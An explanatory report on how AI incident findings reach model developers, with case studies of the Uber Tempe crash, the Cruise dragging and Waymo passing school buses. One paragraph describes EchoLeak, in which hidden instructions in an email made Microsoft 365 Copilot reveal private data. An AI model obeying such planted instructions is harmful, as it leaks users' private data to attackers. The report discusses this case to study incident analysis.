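# How findings from AI incidents get back to the developers of the model

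## From an incident to a changed model

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training. Its developers show it examples or reward it for good results, and adjust its internal numbers (the weights) until it performs well. After release, the model encounters situations that its training did not cover, and some of them go wrong, such as when a car brakes too late or a hospital alarm stays silent. The developers can often correct the model by retraining it, provided someone tells them what happened and why. Aviation and medicine have spent decades building channels for such reports, but the channels for AI are newer and in many places don't exist yet.

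An incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system harmed someone or something, or broke a rule made to prevent harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a car stopping just short of a cyclist. The OECD's note *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls near misses "hazards", while Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both as incidents. Laws and public databases use still other definitions.

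Three roles matter after an incident. The model developer trained the model and can retrain it. The product maker builds a product on a model, which may be its own or another company's. The deployer, such as a hospital, social media platform or robotaxi operator, uses the product on real people or roads. One company can fill all three roles, and whether it does makes a large difference to what happens next.

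### The path and where it breaks

*Designing System Reforms* (Goode, Read and colleagues, 2016), a study of accidents in Australian outdoor recreation, describes learning from an incident as a cycle of reporting, analysis, decision, implementation and follow-up. A failure at any step affects the result. AI adds another step, because the people who investigate a failure and the people who can change the model often work for different organisations. Someone has to notice and record the event, an investigator has to find a cause, the finding has to reach the model developer, someone has to change something, and someone has to check that the change worked.

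Many incidents go unnoticed. A wrong answer in fluent prose sets off no alarm, and the person it misled may never find out. Developers run automatic monitors over their systems, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Engineers watch running services closely, so harms such as bad advice to an individual probably go unnoticed more often. Near misses are recorded even less often. Mature high-risk industries collect them routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

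To work out why a model did something, an investigator needs the exact input, the output and whatever happened in between, but companies delete these records for legitimate reasons of privacy and cost. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The log may therefore be gone if a patient's injury is discovered six weeks after the model was used.

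Good records do not guarantee that investigators will find the cause of an incident either. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, points out that an AI system's behaviour depends heavily on where it runs and what data it runs on, and that faults can enter at many stages of its life, including during the response to an earlier incident. A system's outward behaviour also reveals little about what caused it.

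Even if the investigator succeeds, company lawyers have a reason to keep the finding inside the company, because a memo that helps engineers understand how a product hurt someone also helps the injured person's lawyer. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, raised this overlap between safety data and product liability at a US government workshop in May 2026. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, the database's founder, McGregor (2026), advises companies to start by integrating their legal and engineering efforts.

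A developer that receives the finding may still do nothing with it. Goode and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied how to investigate accidents, as if a good analysis led automatically to a good fix. Investigation manuals give little guidance on designing the fix. Hospitals have had reporting systems for two decades, and the link between analysis and fix is weak there too. In *Analysis of incident reports in information systems for patient safety management*, which covers deaths and other serious outcomes, most of the analyses contained no improvement action, and the recorded cause was usually an immediate one involving frontline staff. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025), health professionals' most common complaint about the process (19 of 65 remarks) was that reporting rarely leads to concrete change.

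Checking whether a fix worked leaves the least public evidence of any step. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from three public incident collections, each represented by one news article, and classified the responses in the roughly 6,900 that mentioned any. Investigations were the most frequent response, appearing in 30% to 43% of the classified entries depending on the collection. Retraining and engineering fixes seldom make the news because companies carry them out in private, and the researchers did not test whether any announced measure was carried out or worked. Press coverage is therefore a fair guide to who promised to investigate, but poor evidence of whether the model improved.

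### Three arrangements

How far a finding must travel to reach the model's developer depends on who owns each part of the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry as a network in which upstream organisations supply models, data, chips or computing power to downstream ones. Its map, built from more than 13,000 public documents, contains about 9,700 organisations. Three simpler patterns are enough to follow a single incident.

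A robotaxi firm may train its own driving software, build the service and run the cars. Because the same company has the camera footage, the engineers and the power to retrain the software, it can turn an incident into a training example within days. The remaining obstacles are those within the company and the difficulty outsiders have in learning what it found.

Vendors of hospital software tend to train one model and sell it to many hospitals. Only the vendor can retrain the model, but it doesn't see the patients, and each hospital sees only its own. A failure that affects one patient in two thousand may look like bad luck at every hospital, and only someone who combines cases from many hospitals would recognise a pattern.

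The path is longest when a company builds its product on another company's model, as when a start-up uses a general-purpose language model to make a tool that drafts letters for law firms. A law firm complains to the start-up, because its contract is with the start-up and it may not know which model the tool uses. The start-up then has to decide whether the fault is its own. It has little reason to write to the model developer unless it concludes that the fault lies elsewhere. The developer has many such customers and has never heard of the law firm.

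Neither company can see enough to settle the matter alone. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) explains that downstream developers have limited access to an upstream model and cannot probe it as they would their own. The model developer may see the text going through, but its automatic filters screen for harmful or forbidden content and would not catch a wrong date in a letter. *Position is Power* (2025) describes the same difficulty with system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places in front of every conversation. Each organisation in the chain can add its own, often without the others knowing. If the model begins to show bias against some group, none of them can tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the two combined. Researchers use the term "accountability horizon" for this limit on how far along the chain anyone can see.

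*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the organisation that uses the system: suppliers keep it confidential, they do not know that they created the risk, or the risk arises only when the parts interact. This argument is about information passing down the supply chain, but all three obstacles also hinder information passing back up to the model's developers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists clear handoffs and escalation paths between model developers, platforms and deployers among the conditions for effective incident response. Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, was still planning its recommendations for AI misuse and malfunction when it gave the presentation *AI Incident Management* in May 2026.

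The one advantage of the long path is that if the finding reaches the developer and the developer retrains the model, the correction can carry over to every product built on that model.

### What counts as the cause

Accident investigators have an established method for assigning causes, and AI investigations borrow its terms. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. Outside organisations provide expertise while investigators gather facts, but only the board analyses those facts, and its five members vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024). The probable cause is the formal statement of what caused the accident. A contributing factor is a condition that made the accident more likely or worse.

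In one small accident, a tug driver pushed a regional jet backwards into another jet's tail while a colleague on the ground was signalling to stop. The NTSB said the probable cause was the lack of communication between the two workers and the driver's failure to watch for signals. It listed lightning near the airport as a contributing factor because the lightning had led the ground crew to stop wearing headsets. A manager who reads past the probable cause may look for a way to talk to tug drivers during thunderstorms instead of just retraining the driver.

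IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, wants accident reports to list "contributing factors" instead of "causes". Its position paper *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that the media often read only the paragraph headed "causes", and that this paragraph reduces a complex set of circumstances to somebody's avoidable error. Australia and Brazil are among the countries that already avoid the word "cause". The argument applies fairly well to AI, because a report that names a careless user as the cause gives a model developer nothing to act on.

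Ezell and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. They sort the factors behind an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors come last in the chain of events leading to the harm.

| Kind of factor | What it covers | Records that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
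| System | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs for each version |
| Contextual | How the user set the task, which tools the agent had, what information it found | User prompts, web pages and other outside material, each tool's version, state and errors |
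| Cognitive | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

Here, "cognitive" describes a visible flaw in what the agent did and does not imply a human-like mind. The written reasoning, responses and actions help with all three kinds of factor. For cognitive errors, there is little other evidence, apart from rerunning the same version of the system under the same settings. The written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it does not always match the process that produced the answer. In a long supply chain, the records are also split between companies, with the model developer holding training documents and the product maker holding scaffolding logs.

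Ezell and colleagues try the scheme on EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but public advisories left out the logs. Outsiders can tell that the scaffolding failed to catch the malicious text, but not whether the model mistook the text for a request from the user or recognised it as foreign and followed it anyway. These two faults would probably need different training.

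### One failure, four diagnoses

In an invented case, a company sells heating engineers an assistant built on another company's language model. An engineer asks it for the correct pressure of a "Type 24" boiler. An old boiler and a new one share that name. The assistant gives the figure for the old boiler, and the engineer sets the new one to that pressure. A seal fails and the customer's kitchen floods.

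The heating firm blames the user for leaving out the serial number, and its correction is a rule that users must always type the number and compare the answer with the plate on the boiler. Someone at the product maker blames the system prompt and wants to delete the line "answer briefly and do not ask questions back". A colleague blames the product, because nobody had loaded the new boiler's manual into the library that the assistant searches, and wants to add it. The fourth diagnosis is that the model learned to guess from its training data, because the people who rated its answers rated confident replies above requests for clarification. Only the model developer can correct that, with new examples and ratings that favour asking.

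All four can be true at once. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the vague question and the missing manual are contextual factors, the prompt and the ratings are system factors, and the guess is a cognitive error of understanding.

International aviation rules define a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. With software, an investigator can test this directly by running the event again. Say the product maker replays the question 100 times and gets the wrong figure 70 times. It gets the wrong figure 5 times with the serial number included, 40 times without the no-questions line, and 10 times with the new manual loaded. So the missing serial number, the no-questions line and the old manual were all contributing factors. The product maker cannot run the fourth test, because it cannot retrain the model.

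The company will sensibly load the manual, which will fix the problem with the boilers. But the model will still guess when a question is ambiguous, and a farming assistant built on the same model may guess about pesticide doses. Once the company has fixed its own product, it no longer has its main reason to report the problem to the developer.

Seven corrections were possible in this incident. Two of them change the model itself through training, using either new training data or a new objective, which changes what the training rewards. A developer can also add an evaluation, such as a set of ambiguous questions that every new version must handle before release. A test made from a past failure is called a regression test. It doesn't fix the fault, but it makes the developer less likely to release it again unknowingly. The other four corrections leave the model unchanged. They are a filter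 that blocks certain inputs or outputs, a different prompt, a repair to the product around the model (here, loading the missing manual), and a different operating procedure for the people who use the system. These four are quick to make and easy to undo, and product makers or deployers can make at least some of them without asking anyone.

Training changes are not always the better choice. Retraining takes longer, and Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that some direct edits to a model worsen its performance on unrelated tests. Where the real trouble was a missing manual, retraining would be the wrong repair. What matters is whether the correction fits the diagnosis, and whether anyone looked far enough up the chain to make the right one. Five questions bring that out in any case, whatever the industry:

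1. How did anyone notice the failure?
2. What did the investigation name as the cause, and what as contributing factors?
3. Who received the finding, and was the model developer among them?
4. What changed: the model, its evaluations, or something around it?
5. Did the change work, and who checked?

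## The Uber crash in Tempe and the Cruise crash in San Francisco

Uber and Cruise each developed their own driving software, fitted it to cars and ran those cars on public streets, so findings about a crash did not have to pass from one company to another. Investigators have published unusually detailed accounts of both crashes, so readers can see how they divided the cause among the software, the people and the company.

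### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data.

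| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
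| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected her when she was about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict her path. It based its predictions on a likely goal for each type of object. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object had no goal and would stay where it was. The software refined this guess with the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. The woman's classification kept changing, so the software kept losing the record that she had been walking steadily from left to right. When a classification did hold for a moment, the software predicted that a car or bicycle would continue along the neighbouring lane, out of the Volvo's way.

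A correct label might not have been enough either. Uber's designers had not included crossing a road away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. The software could still have predicted such a path from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its course for safety drivers covered jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they met them during tests. By the time of the crash, the test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

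At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software placed her in the car's path. Avoiding her now required braking harder than Uber's limit for the software of 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. In that situation, the software was designed to hold back braking for one second, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the driver could take over. The driver got no warning when this pause began. After the pause, the software could brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently, and it started this response 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its braking limit, so even without the pause it could not have done so in the 1.2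 seconds left.

The Volvo had come from the factory with an automatic emergency brake that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, assuming ideal sensors and 20 variations of the woman's walk. The emergency brake came on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the 20 runs the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

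### The safety driver and her employer

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment". The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, including most of the last six seconds. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react.

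The contributing factors the board listed include Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, its ineffective oversight of safety drivers and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The board attributed all three to Uber's poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's weak oversight of testing.

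About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera faced the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones. This was a warning, but Uber treated the problem as a matter of individual discipline, retraining nine of the drivers and dismissing the other nine.

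### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and did not return to public roads until December 2018, after it had changed the software, the car and the crew.

| At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|
| Software discarded an object's past positions when its classification changed | Software keeps them |
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Crossing there is a possible goal |
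| One-second pause before emergency braking | No pause |
| Full permitted braking only if it would prevent the crash | Also to soften a crash |
| Braking could build up at 5 metres per second cubed | 20 metres per second cubed |
| Volvo's emergency brake off | On, with Uber's radars moved to another frequency |
| One safety driver, rarely checked | Two, with a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away |

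Uber tested the changes by rerunning the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the changes worked, because Uber ran the test itself on the one event that had prompted them, and six months of ordinary development also separated the two versions. Keeping an object's history explains the better prediction, but it doesn't explain why the newer software recognised a pedestrian where the older one had alternated between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Retraining may have played a part, though the NTSB does not list it among the changes. By then, Uber was testing on the road only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, where it reported no increase in false alarms.

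### Whether naming the driver lets the developer off

The probable cause of the Tempe crash includes the operator's distraction by her phone but not the software's failure to predict the woman's path. That failure is also missing from the contributing factors and appears only in the board's longer list of findings, so anyone who stops at the probable cause, as IFALPA fears the media do, won't learn of it. Yet it meets the usual test for a contributing factor, because Uber's own simulation suggests that better prediction would have made the crash less likely.

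The board did this because it expected experimental software to fail and wanted to know what would protect people on the road when it did. Uber had disabled the factory emergency braking system, removed the second crew member, and barely supervised the one who remained. The board also called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. If people predictably stop watching, relying on one person's attention is also a design error by the company.

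One could also reply that the recommendations dealt with the design, whatever the headline said. For the most part they did not. The board made six:

- It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to make developers submit a safety self-assessment before testing, and to evaluate what they submit.
- It asked Arizona to require an application that covers crash risks and inattentive drivers, and to have experts judge each application before granting a permit.
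- It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to tell the states about the crash and urge them to adopt the same two measures.
- It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, meaning a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks.

None of these recommendations involves changing the software. Uber had changed it nearly a year before the board adopted its report in November 2019. Uber was formally a party to the investigation, and investigators told its staff in meetings about safety problems as they found them. Uber learned of the engineering findings through those meetings and its own reviews.

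The objection therefore applies to the report's probable cause statement, but not to the report as a whole. It matters most for other developers, who were not in the meetings and might read only the summary.

The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. A company's internal inquiry lacks this advantage. Companies still have reasons to be careful about what they give the board, but Uber gave investigators a comprehensive set of data from the trip.

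### Recommendations without force

The NTSB, which also has an open investigation of Waymo's robotaxis, cannot order anyone to carry out its recommendations. NHTSA can enforce vehicle safety standards and act on defects, and states can refuse permits. The NTSB instead publishes its recommendations and keeps asking about them. It gives each one a number and a named recipient, then grades the response. For example, it rated carmakers' overall response to a 2017 recommendation on monitoring drivers' attention "Open–Acceptable Response".

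The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives closing dates for two of the six Tempe recommendations. The board closed the one to the motor vehicle administrators in December 2020 and the one to Uber in April 2024. The four without closing dates were addressed to NHTSA and Arizona. A closed recommendation has not necessarily been carried out, because the board also closes recommendations that the recipient has rejected or that later events have made irrelevant.

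Some authorities acted without waiting for a recommendation from the NTSB. Pennsylvania published guidance on testing automated vehicles in July 2018, and members of the task force behind it told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change its general rules, so when the NTSB published its report, another company could still have tested there just as Uber had.

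### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran robotaxis with no safety driver. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. The Cruise car stopped, then almost immediately moved again and dragged her about 20 feet.

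Cruise (2024) released two investigations of these events in a single filing. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the woman either, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and stayed stopped.

After a collision, Cruise's software either made an emergency stop or pulled over, depending partly on where the other party had struck the car. To work out the location, it used its most recent tracking of nearby objects. The woman was lying on the road with only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, in view of the car's lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light). The resulting track did not match her real position, and the software recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over into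 the outermost lane.

The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's digital map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software did not treat the spot as a stopping place and drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. It finally stopped the car immediately after a fault check found that one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others.

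Exponent concluded that the software's mistaken detection of a side impact was the root cause of the dragging, and that the inaccurate track and the map error contributed. Unlike in Tempe, the unstable classification of the pedestrian did not affect this part of the accident, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles the same way. Exponent's brief excluded Cruise's safety culture, and Quinn Emanuel's excluded its safety processes. Neither firm could therefore examine why the company had not prepared for such a failure, which was the central question in the NTSB's Uber investigation.

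### The recall

The technical finding reached Cruise's senior managers quickly. By the afternoon of 3 October, engineers had shown them a chart of the car's movements and asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. The cars kept running for another three weeks. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later.

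Meanwhile, Cruise had searched its driving records and run simulations to see whether the fault could recur. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise recalled 950 units of the driving software and updated the part that detects collisions and selects the response. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have stayed where it was on 2 October. The filing lists no correction to the map and no improvement in detecting a person under the car. It also doesn't specify whether Cruise retrained a model or rewrote ordinary code.

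### What Cruise told the regulators

Evidence of the dragging existed from the first hour. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, but that information did not reach Cruise's leaders. A manager used the car's data to work out what had happened and posted the finding to colleagues at 3:45 on the morning after the crash. More than 100 employees had the information before that day's meetings with officials began. Until 10 October, nobody interviewed the remote operators who had been monitoring the car.

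Cruise's staff planned to play the regulators a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In the meeting with NHTSA, the internet connection faltered, the regulators did not see the whole video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video a few hours later. The paralegal who wrote Cruise's report that afternoon did not know about the dragging and left it out, although the federal crash-reporting order calls for details of what happened after a crash. In its ten-day report, Cruise said it had nothing to update. The third report, which Cruise prepared in consultation with GM, was the first to mention the dragging.

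Quinn Emanuel read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but found no evidence that anyone had set out to mislead them. That last conclusion needs some caution, because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. California's motor vehicle department maintained that Cruise had shown it only part of the video, and the firm could not conclusively establish which version the department saw.

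The report also shows how focusing on a human cause can obscure a company's own part in an accident. Early news stories had blamed the robotaxi for the first collision, and Cruise's leaders became absorbed in proving, correctly, that the Nissan's driver was responsible. But the company was still telling reporters that its car had stopped immediately after the impact hours after senior staff knew it hadn't. Cruise's early statements about the Nissan left out Cruise's own part, whereas in Tempe the human cause at least came with a long account of Uber's failings.

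The suspended permit was the first penalty. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations. In 2024 Cruise accepted fines from NHTSA, the Justice Department and California's utilities commission, all for its reporting of the crash rather than the car's driving.

### What became of the two programmes

When the NTSB presented its findings in 2019, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Uber had embraced the lessons of the crash, according to Transport Topics. Uber expected to need until 2024 to finish its safety management system. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, and the public record does not show how much of the revised software or the new procedures remained in use after the sale.

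Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) records that supervised driving restarted in May 2024. Those cars were unlikely to test the fix on the road, because Cruise estimated that the dangerous situation might not occur in 10 million miles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) says the agency closed its investigation in January 2025 because the recall was meant to address the defect and because Cruise had ceased operations, with none of its software left on public roads. The agency quoted Cruise's statement about whether the update worked and cited no test of its own.

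Other developers can still use the findings. The NTSB's timeline is close to a specification for a regression test in which a pedestrian pushes a bicycle across several lanes at night. Developers could base another test on the Cruise crash, with a person lying in front of the car. But the NTSB did not recommend that other companies run such a test, and Cruise's recall applied only to Cruise. Cruise also blacked out parts of Exponent's analysis before publishing it, to protect confidential business information.

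## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, controls both its robotaxis and their software, as Uber and Cruise did. Unlike Cruise, it kept its cars running after it made a correction to how they behaved around school buses. The correction was therefore tested on the road, where the cars went on passing stopped buses.

In the United States, a school bus that is letting children on or off flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Drivers must stop and stay stopped until the bus folds the arm back. On a road without a central divider, this generally applies to oncoming traffic too. Most violations hurt nobody, but each one is an incident even if no child was nearby, because the rule exists to protect a child who steps out from behind the bus.

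### A video from Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. A video reached the news, and on 17 October NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of its defect investigations. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists a single incident, but the investigators thought there had very likely been others, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

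In Austin, Texas, school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and the school district's police had been ticketing Waymo. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the company paid each ticket on time, which Pickford, a district police official, took as proof that it knew about the violations. The district eventually counted 19 violations that autumn, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

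Phil Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* attributes Austin's larger number mainly to the cameras, since reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation. The cars didn't necessarily drive worse in Austin. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, suggests that other school districts consider fitting cameras when robotaxis arrive.

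Waymo had also noticed the problem through its own monitoring, which picked up an event on the day of the Atlanta video. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. It is unclear whether this was the Atlanta car, which NHTSA described as stopping first. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found a cause.

### Out of the way of the bus

Waymo explained the cause two months later in a defect report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to move if they were holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem.

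In August 2025 Waymo released a new version of the software, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The update changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

After the repair, the car no longer put getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo also made other, unspecified improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses. The description suggests that engineers changed how the car chooses an action and may have left the prediction method alone. If so, a car could still wrongly calculate that it was blocking a bus, but it would no longer act on the mistake. Developers usually train the part of the software that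 makes predictions, so the August release may well have involved a training change, but Waymo did not say whether training was involved in either the fault or the repair.

Koopman asked whether the cars had always passed school buses or had only started that autumn. According to Waymo, the behaviour was new. The company's tests before the August release had therefore missed a regression, a fault that a new version introduces into something that used to work.

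### The update and the 19 violations

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Installation ran from 5 to 17 November. On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district to reassure it that software updates were in place.

The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

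Waymo refused to pause. Pickford told the Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. A ticket can change one human driver's habits within a day, but a robotaxi's behavior doesn't change until engineers change the software, which then changes the whole fleet. In Austin, Waymo kept getting tickets for weeks while every car ran the faulty version.

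The five violations in November are weak evidence against the repair, because Waymo was still installing it. The last ticket that Waymo linked to the fault dates from 14 November, three days before installation ended. The violations do count against Waymo's letter to the district, which it sent on the day installation began.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least seven of the 19 violations counted by the Austin school district unexplained. Some of those may not have led to a citation by then, or Waymo may have thought they had a different cause.

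### A recall of software already replaced

Four days after the district's letter, Tanya Topka, who directs the NHTSA office that investigates defects, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those hours, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and on 10 December the company filed recall 25E-084, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

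A recall of an ordinary car tells the owner to have something repaired. Waymo owns all of its robotaxis, and all 3,067 had received the new software more than three weeks before the filing. Waymo had made a similar filing in May 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), about software older than its November 2024 release.

The December recall therefore changed nothing in the cars, but it put a cause, a remedy and a completion date on the public record, where NHTSA could compare them with later events. If Waymo had installed the update without a recall, outsiders would have known that the cars were still passing buses, but not that the company considered the fault corrected on 17 November.

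### The remote worker's "No"

The clearest account of a later violation is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, which is investigating the Austin incidents separately from NHTSA. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on an undivided street with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out when a Waymo robotaxi passed it.

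An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent a question to remote assistance, a service where people elsewhere advise the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and nobody crashed.

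The worker's answer was wrong, but the investigators have not attributed the event to human error. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this preliminary account in March, and it was still investigating in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The account leaves out what the worker could see, how much time there was to answer and how Waymo had trained the worker. It also doesn't explain why the software needed to ask about a bus for which it had already stopped. In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) wrote for Reuters that the passing cars had prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

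Waymo's design also contributed, because the company chose to let a car act on that answer. It could instead require a car to stay stopped whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, or to ask a second person before passing anything that might be a school bus. Either rule would sometimes leave a robotaxi blocking a road unnecessarily, and avoiding that is presumably one reason Waymo has remote workers.

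The January event also doesn't appear to have been caused by the fault in the recall. The autumn cars drove on because their software calculated that they were in the bus's way. The January car was waiting on the far side of the street, and its query suggests that the software had low confidence in its reading of the bus's signals. If so, the car could have passed the bus even if the November repair worked as Waymo intended. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later between another Waymo car and a bus on a special-needs route.

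### Whether the fix worked

The Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The total had risen by five since November, over about eight weeks that included the winter holidays. The pace seems to have slowed, though the numbers are small.

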